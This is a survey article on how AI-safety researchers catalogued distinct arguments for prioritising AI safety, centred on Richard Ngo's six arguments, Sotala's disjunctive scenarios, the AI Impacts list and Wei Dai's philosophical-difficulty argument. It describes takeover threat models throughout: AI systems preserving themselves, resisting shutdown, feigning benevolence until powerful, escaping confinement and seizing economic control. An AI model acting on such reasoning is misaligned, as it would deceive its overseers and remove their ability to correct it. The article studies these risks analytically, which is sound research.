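# Catalogues of the separate arguments for prioritizing AI safety, 2019 to 2021

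## What was being argued for by the start of 2019

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of its early literature concerned machines that nobody had yet built, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. By 2019 people in the field broadly agreed that the problem deserved more researchers and more money, but they disagreed about why, and over the next three years several of them tried to list the different reasons separately. Most of those reasons either grew out of one older argument or were responses to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed that argument between about 2000 and 2014. This classic case is that a single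 misaligned superintelligence would quickly seize control of the future.

Alignment means getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what its overseers intend, and misalignment is the failure to achieve this. The term leaves open whose intentions count. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) allow the overseer to be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so a system that faithfully serves a tyrant would still count as aligned with the tyrant. A discontinuity is a jump in AI capability, much faster than the earlier trend, that leaves little time to correct errors.

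An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Scholars define the term differently, but Vold and Harris (2021) found in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* that nearly all count extinction and few count only extinction. Unlike an ordinary global catastrophe, such an event affects all or almost all later generations. A pandemic, for example, might kill a large part of humanity but leave survivors who rebuild.

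### From danger to priority

A case for prioritizing AI safety has to show that AI is dangerous, that extra work would change the outcome (tractability), and that too few people are already doing that work (neglect). Neglect matters because newcomers to a crowded field usually add less.

Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) reports an argument about tractability from a 2018 talk by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Garfinkel argued that even if AGI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, work on it matters only if there are feasible ways to influence the long-term effects, and that there may have been none for the industrial revolution. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's book, makes tractability a separate premise. The first four premises lead to a superintelligence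 that captures the resources of the accessible universe and uses them in ways humans would not want. The fifth is that safety work has a non-trivial chance of making this noticeably less likely. Someone who accepts the first four but rejects the fifth could reasonably work on another cause, such as malaria.

In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), Garfinkel had serious doubts about the classic case but still rated AI work above most alternatives, because there were plausible ways to help and few people were pursuing them. Someone could also take the danger seriously and still decide to work on something else. *List of arguments against working on AI safety* includes the objections that enough people already work on the problem and that the same effort would do more good in some other cause.

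### The classic case

There are only a few main texts. Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) is the usual early reference, and Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) presented the same ideas in a few pages in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom (2012) stated the two theses about goals on which the argument depends in *The Superintelligent Will*, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the fullest version of the whole argument. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

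The argument starts from a model of how such a machine would choose. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and a higher number means that the agent prefers the outcome more. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action *a* for which

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

is greatest, where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is its utility. Why expect a superintelligence to behave like this? The usual answer is that anything else is irrational in a way that costs the agent something. If an agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, for example, a clever bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look favorable and together guarantee a loss. Bostrom himself thought this proved less than it seems to. An agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that simply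 declines to bet, loses little by leaving some incoherence in place.

The formula does not fix what U should be. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so the thesis is compatible with there being moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being. A machine could lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts and still plan just as effectively.

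So the designers have to supply a goal that reflects human values, which Yudkowsky and colleagues describe as extremely complicated in ways that people cannot see by looking inward. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. An obvious fix is to ask for a million paperclips and then a safe shutdown. But in their retelling, Burden and colleagues explain that the machine can never be quite certain it has made a million. Each recount raises the probability a little, so it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks what people want under ordinary conditions stops tracking it once someone optimizes hard for the measure.

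A badly chosen goal might still be harmless if the machine pursued it quietly in a corner. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the reason for thinking it would not. Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, and he lists five:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can go on promoting its goal;
- goal-content integrity, because a future self with a different goal would stop promoting the present one;
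- cognitive enhancement;
- better technology;
- more resources.

Even a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would therefore have reason, in many situations, to acquire unlimited resources and remove whatever threatens it. This could give it reason to harm humans without hating them, since they are made of resources and can switch machines off. Yudkowsky and colleagues titled their section on the subject "Indifference, Not Malice".

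An off switch does not obviously help. Burden and colleagues summarize work by Nate Soares and others on what utility a machine should assign to its own shutdown. The machine has reason to resist shutdown if the value is too low, and to provoke its overseers into pressing the button if it is too high. If the value is set to make the machine indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

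Another argument was that AI might improve too quickly for people to fix these problems. The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdoes humans at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Yudkowsky and colleagues allowed that diminishing returns might slow this "intelligence explosion", but they gave reasons to expect it to be fast. They thought software was the bottleneck, and if so, by the time someone wrote the right program there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also saw no reason for progress to pause at the human level, since humans are only the first species capable of a technological civilization and possibly the least intelligent species that could build one. Testing would not give much warning either, because an unsafe system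 might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough not to need to. At that point it would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination.

The speed premise also supports Bostrom's strongest claims about unlimited resource acquisition. Those claims concern a superintelligence without serious rivals, which a very fast takeoff would produce. Where several agents of similar power compete, he wrote, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways nobody yet fully understood.

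Reconstructions of the argument differ in how strong a conclusion they reach. Vold and Harris, who complained that authors had rarely laid out its structure, rebuilt it as four numbered premises, which support only the conclusion that it is *possible* to build AI systems that pose an existential threat. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, centers on a stronger thesis, that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. The orthogonality thesis cannot justify the stronger conclusion, because it concerns which minds could exist, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Two further claims are needed: that a simple goal is easier to install than a humane one, which Bostrom thought probable, and that there will be no time to correct a mistake.

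Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in a 2025 book. Its online supplement, *Instrumental Convergence*, again attributes the danger to indifference.

### Objections before 2019

By the end of 2018, critics had disputed two of the steps. The economist Robin Hanson argued against a sudden leap in machine intelligence in the exchange that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also rejected a very fast and discontinuous rise. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, and the safety researcher Rohin Shah both disputed that expected utility maximization was a relevant model of advanced AI. Shah proposed asking instead how goal-directed a system is.

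The first pair of objections matters because much of the argument depends on the speed premise. Garfinkel argued in the interview that if capability grows gradually, people will probably see mild versions of each safety failure before extreme ones, and will have had some chance to respond. The second pair challenges an earlier step in the argument, its description of the machine itself. In support of these objections, Burden and colleagues add that humans are the most generally intelligent species known and do not obviously maximize a utility function. If humans don't, then maximizing is unnecessary for human-level intelligence, though a superintelligence might still do it.

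Christiano and Shah kept working on AI safety anyway, for other reasons. A reader of Bostrom's book in 2018 would have had trouble finding those reasons set out in one place.

### Sotala's disjunctive scenarios

Sotala had already started on a list. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) described four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans, including a gradual one in which AI takes over a growing share of the economy and people hand it control. He stressed that the four are not mutually exclusive. He expanded this work in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, and summarized it in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018).

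His complaint was that most discussion followed a single story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Concentrating on that story makes people likely to miss the alternatives. It also invites the fair criticism that so specific a prediction needs a lot of details to come true together. The arithmetic is simple. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a probability of about 33%. Three independent routes to disaster with a probability of only 10% each give a 27% chance that at least one of them happens. (The figures are for illustration and are not Sotala's.)

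Sotala therefore broke the story into parts and listed alternatives for each. An AI might do great damage without superintelligence if it had "crucial capabilities" such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. Instead of the AI escaping, its owners might release it for profit, on principle or out of desperation, or might keep it nominally confined but follow its advice every time. The AI might also act before it had a decisive advantage. If two AIs each feared that the other would move first, both would have reason to act early, even with poor odds of success. For this case Sotala introduced the term "major strategic advantage", meaning enough of an advantage to threaten a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths.

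Different choices from the lists combine into different scenarios, including the classic takeover. In another, which Sotala called "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak and misaligned systems attack because they expect stronger rivals to appear, and they do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them. When a commenter asked whether the aim was to persuade doubters or to show where safeguards might work, Sotala said it was both.

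Adding more routes to catastrophe raises the total probability only to the extent that the routes can fail independently. A reader who doubts that AIs will have aims of their own that conflict with human interests will find most of Sotala's scenarios less likely, however many there are.

### What a catalogue can list

Sotala listed scenarios. Later authors listed other things, and their lists are hard to compare without keeping the kinds of entry apart.

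| Unit | What one entry is | Example | If the entry fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Premises leading to the conclusion that AI safety deserves priority | AGI will matter as much as the industrial revolution, and people can influence how it goes | This reason is gone; others may stand |
| Category of cause | A kind of origin from which harm can come | Misuse: people use AI with malicious aims | Harm may still come from other origins |
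| Assumption | A premise that a given argument cannot do without | Capability will jump discontinuously | Every argument that needs it fails |
| Hypothesis | A disputed claim, which people can believe to different degrees | An AI with human-level research ability would soon become superintelligent | Confidence in connected claims shifts |
| Scenario | A described course of events ending in catastrophe | Firms hand decisions to AI until nobody can take them back | One path closes |

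Assumptions and hypotheses differ more in how an author uses them than in their content. An author treats discontinuity as an assumption when asking whether the classic case works without it, and as a hypothesis when asking how likely it is and what else would follow from it. A hypothesis is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their conclusion.

Researchers were classifying the causes of AI risk before the catalogues of 2019. According to *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Roman Yampolskiy sorted dangerous AI in 2015 by whether the danger arises before or after a system goes into use and by whether its cause is internal or external. In 2017 Barrett and Baum proposed fault trees, diagrams that combine the ways a system can fail with the ways its protections can fail. A classification of this sort can be complete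 without giving a reason to work on AI safety, because it covers the harms that could occur but doesn't argue that they are likely or tractable.

Comparing a count of scenarios with a count of arguments is not very useful, because ten scenarios may all illustrate one argument, and two arguments that look independent may need the same assumption. In January 2019 Ngo published a list of arguments and claimed that a person could believe any one of them without believing the others.

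## Richard Ngo's list of six arguments, January 2019

In January 2019, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held the Beneficial AGI conference. Ngo had thought that the various arguments he had come across about AI safety were facets of one idea, but people at the conference had such varied reasons for prioritizing it that he changed his mind. On January 23 he published *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, which lists six arguments that he considered serious but did not necessarily endorse.

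Ngo cites the talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018). Answering questions afterward, Garfinkel had recommended a similar exercise, which was to ask people who worry about AI exactly which reasons they find compelling. He had started doing this himself and found that the reasons were diverse and that many had not been written up, though people meant to write blog posts about them.

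Ngo's test of distinctness is that a person can believe any one argument without the others. This is demanding if read strictly, because for each of the six there has to be a coherent position on which that argument succeeds and the other five fail. Ngo did not insist on the strict reading. He called his categories rather subjective and admitted a good deal of overlap. Two arguments can also pass the test even if the truth of one makes the other more likely.

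The list runs roughly from the most specific and actionable argument to the most general. *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance* gives an example from each end. The highly specific argument is that AI capable of transforming the world may arrive this century, that a particular failure scenario would then be plausible, and that this scenario would destroy most of the value of the long-term future. The highly general one is that such AI may arrive this century and would then probably be one of the best opportunities to improve the long-term future. The general argument has fewer steps to dispute, but it gives researchers much less guidance on what to work on.

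### Maximisers and target loading

"Maximisers are dangerous" summarizes the classic argument in one paragraph. Ngo noted that most of the other arguments come from it or build on it.

One of its premises is that nobody can write down a utility function that precisely describes human values. In his talk, Garfinkel doubted that this matters as much as it seems to. Machine-learning engineers already get systems to do things that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognizing faces or flying a helicopter, and he saw no clear reason why human preferences should be different. He also thought the usual story, in which a machine becomes extremely capable and then someone gives it a goal, had the order wrong. In machine learning, engineers generally begin with a goal or a source of feedback, and the system becomes more capable as it trains.

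The target loading problem is what remains even if people know exactly what they want. The argument is short:

1. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make an agent that actually tries to do what its designers have in mind.
2. If people build a superintelligent AGI before solving this problem, its goals will not be the ones they meant to give it.
3. A superintelligent AGI with unintended goals would cause a catastrophe.

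Ngo states the first two steps and leaves the reader to infer the third. He defines an AGI's goals as those an observer would ascribe to it, so the machine need not contain a written goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of ascribing goals the intentional stance.

Ngo's example is evolution, which selected humans only for genetic fitness but produced a species that wants many other things and invented contraception. In machine learning, a designer can assign rewards to only a finite number of cases. A neural network has to extrapolate from those cases to all others, and it may do so in ways no human would. Many different goals fit the same rewarded cases, so good behavior in training does not show which goal the network has learned.

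Evolution is only one case, and natural selection could not plan ahead or inspect a brain and adjust it, whereas engineers can do both to some extent. The example is therefore better evidence that this failure is possible than that it is likely.

Ngo described target loading as a more general version of the "inner optimiser problem". The inner optimiser problem is the worry that training will produce a system that searches for ways to achieve an objective different from the one used in training. Target loading avoids having to define what counts as an optimizer. Ngo credited Nate Soares with explaining the distinction to him.

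The difference between knowing human values and pursuing them became more important as language models improved. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young of the research group AI Impacts posted *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One reader replied that people had found it easier to believe that bad goals were unavoidable when natural language understanding seemed hard, but that models that learn from human writing have a fairly sophisticated understanding of human motivations. This is a good objection to the premise that human values are too complicated to convey to a machine. It is a much weaker objection to the target loading argument, because a system can understand what people want without trying to bring it about.

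### The prosaic alignment problem

Christiano's argument, as Ngo summarizes it, does not depend on a single superintelligence or a sudden jump:

1. People may well build "prosaic AGI", which replicates human behavior, without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence.
2. Shortly after such AIs reach human level, or even before, they become the world's dominant economic actors. They control the most important corporations, earn most of the money and have enough political influence that people cannot coordinate to limit their use.
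3. Companies or countries that slow down to align their AI more closely with their values lose out to those that don't.
4. As AIs pass human level, their decisions become too complex for people to understand or give feedback on, unless someone develops new techniques for this.
5. People can then no longer correct differences between the AIs' values and their own, and AIs that do not prioritize human values end up with most of the resources of the far future.

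If AGI will resemble existing machine learning, as the exception in the fourth step says, researchers can start developing techniques for overseeing it using the systems they already have. These techniques have to be effective without making a company's AI much slower or more expensive, or they will not survive the competition described in the third step.

The second step is the easiest to doubt. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the wiki page behind the 2024 post, gives two objections to a similar argument. The first is that people do not generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at some task, even when it makes many decisions for them. The second is that people deal with companies more competent than any individual by checking which ones they can trust and making them compete for customers, and could do the same with AI systems.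 The second objection depends on people being able to tell when an AI is serving them badly, an ability they gradually lose if the fourth step is right.

Ngo added that aligning many agents with many people is much harder than aligning one agent with one person. Two AIs could each be perfectly aligned with different owners and still conflict. He also speculated that other agents might make it harder to align even one. An AI might try to respect human wishes by asking what people would want if it did not manipulate them, but the answer is of little use if another AI would manipulate them instead.

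### When AI does what people intend

Two of Ngo's arguments apply even if alignment succeeds. One is the human safety problem, which he drew mainly from Wei Dai's writing. It claims that no human is "safe", where a safe person is someone whose absolute power would lead to good long-term futures for humanity. If so, an AI that faithfully carries out the values of even a very altruistic person is not enough to ensure a good future.

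A simple version of the argument relies on the corrupting effect of power and on how much of morality is social signalling. Ngo thought a subtler version was stronger. Describing people as mostly rational agents with stable values works in everyday life but fails in extreme cases, such as addictive superstimuli or unusual moral predicaments. Running one person's brain for a billion years is another extreme case, and Ngo thought it very likely that his own values would shift in that time in ways he would not endorse now. A good future requires a person, or a succession of people, to keep broadly acceptable and coherent values over astronomically long periods.

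One reader suggested storing a master copy of the person and giving control to a fresh copy every thirty days. The more obvious response is to trust a group instead. Ngo replied that a committee would probably be less erratic than an individual, but that a large one would have the well-known problems of democracy, which he doubted would last for millennia.

This is a weak reason to work on the problem now. Ngo himself noted that it might be possible to postpone the problem until civilization is stable, and that AGI might help solve it by reducing the drift in values.

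Misuse is more urgent. Under "misuse and vulnerabilities" Ngo gave four routes by which AGI could lead to catastrophe even if it always tried its best to carry out people's intentions:

- AI that outdoes humans at science and engineering could invent very destructive weapons much faster than people can. People might be irrational or malicious enough to use them, especially if the weapons arrive before better ways to coordinate globally. A new technology might also destroy humanity through carelessness or bad luck.
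- AI could disrupt politics, for example through extremely effective psychological manipulation. In an extreme case, automated surveillance and enforcement could give a totalitarian government an unshakeable hold on power.
- People might use AI for huge projects, such as climate engineering or the colonization of the galaxy, without enough oversight. Bugs in software or hardware could then lead to catastrophic mistakes.
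- People could use AI to hack critical infrastructure, including the AIs that run the huge projects. They might exploit ordinary security flaws, feed a system inputs designed to fool it (adversarial examples), or tamper with its training data (data poisoning).

The label doesn't fit all of these, since nobody misuses anything when a bug ruins a climate project.

The argument from misuse requires a reason to think that malicious people will gain more from AI than the people trying to stop them, but not a theory of what machines will want. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* gives the example of terrorist groups, which can at present recruit only from the tiny fraction of talented people who share their ideology. That limit would weaken if anyone with money could buy skilled cognitive labor for any purpose. AI Impacts concluded that considerations of this sort raise the chance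 of disaster, though not massively. It also listed two counterarguments, that people may develop a catastrophic technology and never use it, and that technologies destructive enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

Someone who cares mainly about the very long term has another reason for doubt. Garfinkel said in his talk that, from this admittedly callous perspective, even a mid-sized war might not greatly affect later generations. The main concerns would then be weapons that could kill everyone and a tyranny that could last.

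The misuse argument also supports different work from the arguments about misaligned machines. Security, access restrictions and agreements between governments are more relevant to misuse than better alignment, which does not stop an operator with bad aims and may give them a more reliable tool.

### The argument from large impacts

Ngo's last and most general argument is for people who are very uncertain about how AGI will arrive. AGI will probably have a very large effect on the world, so learning how to direct that effect could be very valuable. In the weak version, AGI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution and will therefore affect the long-term future.

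Garfinkel made his point about tractability in reply to an intuitive argument of this kind, which has three premises: effects on future generations matter most, technology will make the future very different from the present, and AI is likely to be among the technologies that change it most. He found all three plausible but denied that they imply people should work on AI. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, but it is hard to imagine what anyone could have done early in their development to make a lasting and foreseeably good difference. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialization to go well for people today might not have been able to do much to help.

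Garfinkel's criterion is leverage. To have leverage over an outcome, a person has to find something that could go either way and whose result is likely to last far into the future in a foreseeably good or bad form. Importance may be necessary for leverage, but it is not sufficient. He considered whether decisions about AI might become permanent and found few precedents. Choices within major religions have lasted for thousands of years, but few others have lasted even for centuries, and people have rarely been able to tell in advance what would be good to make permanent.

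An audience member objected that AI differs from a steam engine because it solves problems itself. Garfinkel agreed that people might eventually hand so much responsibility to machines that they could not take it back. But if the handover took a thousand years, he was not optimistic that work done now could shape it.

Ngo guessed that AI would be easier to influence than the industrial revolution had been, because it would develop more quickly and power would be more concentrated during the transition. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes speed in an argument that was supposed to work without that assumption. A quick transition also leaves less time to act. Garfinkel argued instead that the area was neglected, estimating that probably fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on technical safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind.

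The strong version is that AGI would make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet. Humans control much of the world because of their intelligence, so entities much more intelligent than humans should end up controlling humanity's future unless there are reliable and feasible ways to prevent it, and nobody has found any so far.

AI Impacts lists objections to this argument too. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Human dominance may owe less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets people store and share what they learn. And powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, while most colonies eventually became independent. The objection about culture is the most serious, because the whole comparison depends on intelligence explaining human dominance. But it is only partly reassuring, since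 AI systems could learn from the same written culture and copy what they learn to one another. The objection about colonies concerns extinction, whereas Ngo's conclusion is only about who has control.

### Applying the test of distinctness

The maximizer and prosaic arguments easily pass Ngo's test. Christiano rejected the sudden jump that the maximizer argument depends on but still feared a gradual loss of control. Conversely, someone who expects a single machine to take over within weeks will think AIs won't have time to acquire the world's corporations. A person can give each scenario some probability but cannot expect both to happen.

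The target loading argument is less independent of the others. An AGI with unintended goals is dangerous only if it has the power to act on them and people cannot correct it, and Ngo's argument includes no premise that these conditions would hold. Someone who accepts the argument has to take that premise from the maximizer argument, the prosaic argument or the claim about a second species. They can reject any one of these and still have a reason for alarm, but they cannot reject all three.

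A reader made the related complaint that the prosaic alignment problem exists only because nobody knows how to make an agent that tries to do what people want, and asked whether it was just a concrete scenario in which the target loading problem leads to catastrophe. Ngo replied that a prosaic catastrophe could also come from outer misalignment, meaning that the designers reward the wrong thing. But he agreed that the two entries were different types of thing. Target loading is a technical problem, while the prosaic argument describes a course of events in which that problem, among others, causes harm. By the time he replied, Ngo no longer thought that his post disentangled the arguments satisfactorily.

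Wei Dai questioned the line between human safety and misuse, because both seemed to him to be aspects of one problem, that humans are not safe agents. He said that if an AI pursuing a good aim accidentally destroyed the world with a new technology, everyone would call it a failure of AI safety, and he asked why the same mistake by people should not be called a failure of human safety. Another reader answered that misuse is about people who are careless or malevolent in the everyday sense, while the human safety problem is that perhaps everyone would be careless or malevolent given enough power and a strange enough situation. Ngo agreed and gave the example of a few unusually wise and benevolent people ruling the world with an AGI that obeyed their practical commands. Misuse would no longer be a worry, but nobody would know whether the rulers' values would stay good over the long term.

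Dai accepted this division but disagreed with the labels and the order. He thought "human safety problems" should also cover the short term. Ngo had listed the human safety problem as more specific than misuse, but Dai thought it was, if anything, more general.

The test fails most clearly for the argument from large impacts. Anyone who thinks that a maximizer will seize the world, or that AIs will come to own most of it, already thinks that AGI will have very large effects. They also think that more intelligent entities will end up in control, which is the conclusion of the strong version. Someone can, however, believe in large impacts and reject the more specific arguments. In *Alignment Newsletter #43*, Shah (2019) therefore treated large impacts as the overarching problem and the other arguments as attempts to make it concrete. Of these, he worried most about target loading and maximizers,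 provided that the maximizer argument referred to goal-directed agents instead of maximizers.

A reader of *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* on another forum suggested a different way to relate the arguments, in which a good outcome has several necessary conditions and people focus on whichever one they find hardest to satisfy. This fits every argument on the list except the one about large impacts. It also explains how people could agree about nearly all the facts and still give different reasons, since they are worried about different conditions.

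A second reader asked whether all six arguments depended on thinking of AGI as an independent agent. Drexler had recently proposed that advanced AI might instead arrive as a comprehensive set of services, each performing particular tasks. Ngo was skeptical, but he said what would follow if Drexler were right. The middle column of the table below gives his answer. The other two columns show what happens to each argument under two other assumptions.

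| Argument | If AI improves gradually | If AI arrives as services | If every AGI does what its operators intend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximisers are dangerous | Fails as stated | Much weaker | Fails |
| Target loading | Stands, with more time for correction | Much weaker | Fails |
| Prosaic alignment | Stands | Somewhat weaker | Mostly fails, though aligned AIs may still conflict |
| Human safety | Stands | Little changed | Stands |
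| Misuse and vulnerabilities | Stands | Little changed | Stands |
| Large impacts | Stands | Little changed | Weak version stands; strong version loses much of its force |

Shah agreed that the arguments from human safety, misuse and large impacts would still apply if Drexler's picture of AI as services were right, but he was unsure about target loading and prosaic alignment. The reader who had asked the question objected that the strong version of the large-impacts argument is about AI as a second species, which services are not. Ngo replied that the conflict was unclear, because ruling out a second species would require the very strong claim that AI will *never* be agent-like.

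The last column shows that if one of the maximizer, target loading and prosaic arguments fails, the other two largely fail as well. Ngo later decided that these three and the strong version of the large impacts argument were aspects of one argument.

### The AI Impacts list

Grace wrote the AI Impacts list with Young and Josh Hart. It has ten entries, most with numbered premises, selected counterarguments and the names of people who probably endorse the argument. The arguments are meant to show that AI may cause extinction or drastically limit human influence over the future, which is a narrower conclusion than Ngo's that AI safety deserves priority. AI Impacts makes no claim like Ngo's about distinctness, and warns that the entries often do not point to independent scenarios or rely on independent evidence, and that some use different concepts to describe the same route to the same catastrophe.

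| Ngo, 2019 | Closest entries on the AI Impacts list, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Maximisers are dangerous; target loading | Competent non-aligned agents |
| Prosaic alignment | Loss of control via inferiority; multi-agent dynamics |
| Human safety | Human non-alignment |
| Misuse and vulnerabilities | Catastrophic tools |
| Large impacts, weak version | Large impacts |
| Large impacts, strong version | Second species |
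| No counterpart | Loss of control via speed; powerful black boxes; expert opinion |

Some of these pairs match less closely than others. "Competent non-aligned agents" combines two of Ngo's arguments, because its premise that people will not work out how to build AI with compatible goals covers both failing to specify the goals and failing to load them. The argument does not mention utility functions or a sudden jump. AI Impacts says a very fast rise in capability would increase a risk that exists for other reasons, whereas Ngo's version of the classic case includes it as a premise.

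"Human non-alignment" concerns disagreement between people rather than drift in one person's values. A utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian might support the same policies today. Given unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the world with machines that produce pleasure, the deep ecologist might return it to nature, and the Christian might build magnificent churches. Each might regard the other two futures as a terrible loss. This could happen within a single lifetime, whereas Ngo's version looked postponable because of its billion-year horizon.

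*Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) quotes Ngo's strong version and treats it as a separate argument. The weak version changed more. AI Impacts (2021) still presented it as an argument about what is worth influencing, and noted that some developments may be easier to influence than others, which was Garfinkel's point. By 2024 the weak version had become the claim that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. Garfinkel's condition no longer applies to this version, but the new premise is easy to dispute. AI Impacts points out that continuing to produce electricity also has enormous effects, yet nobody counts electricity companies as an existential risk.

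Three of the ten arguments have no counterpart in Ngo's list:

- According to the argument from speed, AI could make events move so fast that people have no time for meaningful choices. AI Impacts replies that AI would probably speed up people's ways of participating as well.
- The black-box argument starts from how developers make AI systems, which is by repeatedly adjusting random ones toward the desired behavior. They therefore do not understand the mechanisms that result, and poorly understood systems are more likely to have unwanted effects. The counterargument is that people have long used and improved biological products without understanding them in depth.
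- The argument from expert opinion is that the median member of several relevant groups, including AI researchers, often gives a substantial probability, such as 5%, to extinction or a similar loss of human power.

Expert opinion differs in kind from the other entries, since experts presumably reached their estimates by considering arguments like those. An earlier version of the list left it out.

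AI Impacts considered the argument from powerful agents with bad goals the most suggestive, though "not watertight". Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes how Grace and Young also polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, rated it from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance again. The average estimate was 24% and the median 11%.

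The arguments had little effect. In the main round, 65% of participants kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3%. In the first round, when each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

Human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and speed raised estimates the most. The arguments about new agents, which AI Impacts considered most suggestive, ranked below them. Expert opinion did worst. One reader plausibly suggested that this was because the argument included a figure of 5%, which was often lower than people's own estimates. Readers of the list on the forum LessWrong also voted expert opinion the least compelling.

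The ranking deserves little confidence. Grace and Young included a control "argument" saying only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, which is more reassuring, but every argument scored between 2 and 3 on average. Grace called the poll small and scrappy. It measured how the public responds to brief statements of the arguments, which is poor evidence about which arguments are sound.

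In 2019, Wei Dai told Ngo that his list was missing an argument Dai had made since the early days. Dai argued that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that people find very hard. The AI Impacts list has no separate entry for this argument either.

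## Wei Dai's argument that moral and philosophical error could spoil the future

Ngo took the human safety problem mainly from Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies. The argument Dai missed on the list was a different one. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, stated it in a few paragraphs:

1. A good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard.
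2. Even if everything else about AI goes well, there are only a few known ways to get those answers, or to stay safe until someone has them.
3. People are unreliable, competition is intense and coordination is difficult, so something will probably go wrong on each of these routes.

Dai had already made much of this case in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (August 2013). Dai argued that an AI that rearranges matter on a cosmic scale has to know which arrangements are valuable. That depends partly on which systems are conscious, and so on the philosophy of mind and metaphysics. The AI also needs sound principles of evidence and decision-making, or it could repeat the same mistakes forever.

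A reader of the 2013 post objected that this concern with the whole universe belongs to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Dai replied that someone who cared only about reducing suffering would want to prevent it on an astronomical scale, and would face the same questions. Another reader would have been happy with an AI that improved life on Earth and left the rest of the universe alone. Dai asked how such an AI would stop later colonists from running private simulations of hell. The reader came to agree with another commenter that the AI could stop them by policing people instead of taking over the universe, though it would still have to identify which simulations contain anyone who suffers.

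### Power, values and slow philosophy

Dai's posts combine three claims, about power, human values, and the pace of philosophy. A person can accept any of these and doubt the others.

The claim about power is that no person or institution could safely hold a great deal of it for long. Dai applied this to plans for making AI safe. Shah hoped to train the people who supervise AIs to be unusually careful, so that the AIs would learn to consider whether humanity was ready for a technology before supplying it. Dai pointed out that these supervisors would also have to stop everyone else from running an AI without the same training, and that so much power might corrupt them. Shah agreed this could be a problem but was not sure it ruled out the plan.

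Dai claimed that people's values stop working properly in unfamiliar conditions, even in people whom power has not corrupted. In two short posts in December 2018, he compared people with machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. He had once thought that humans had something like software bugs, which cause bad behavior in rare cases. By then he thought they probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, with a lot of bad behavior outside it.

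One reader thought that gut feeling protects against moral error. If a grand theory of society implies that a class of people must die, people can still feel that killing so many is wrong. Dai replied that instincts developed in a narrow range of situations. If a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient, the player can't tell by instinct whether shutting it down is wrong. Leaving it running isn't automatically safe either, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

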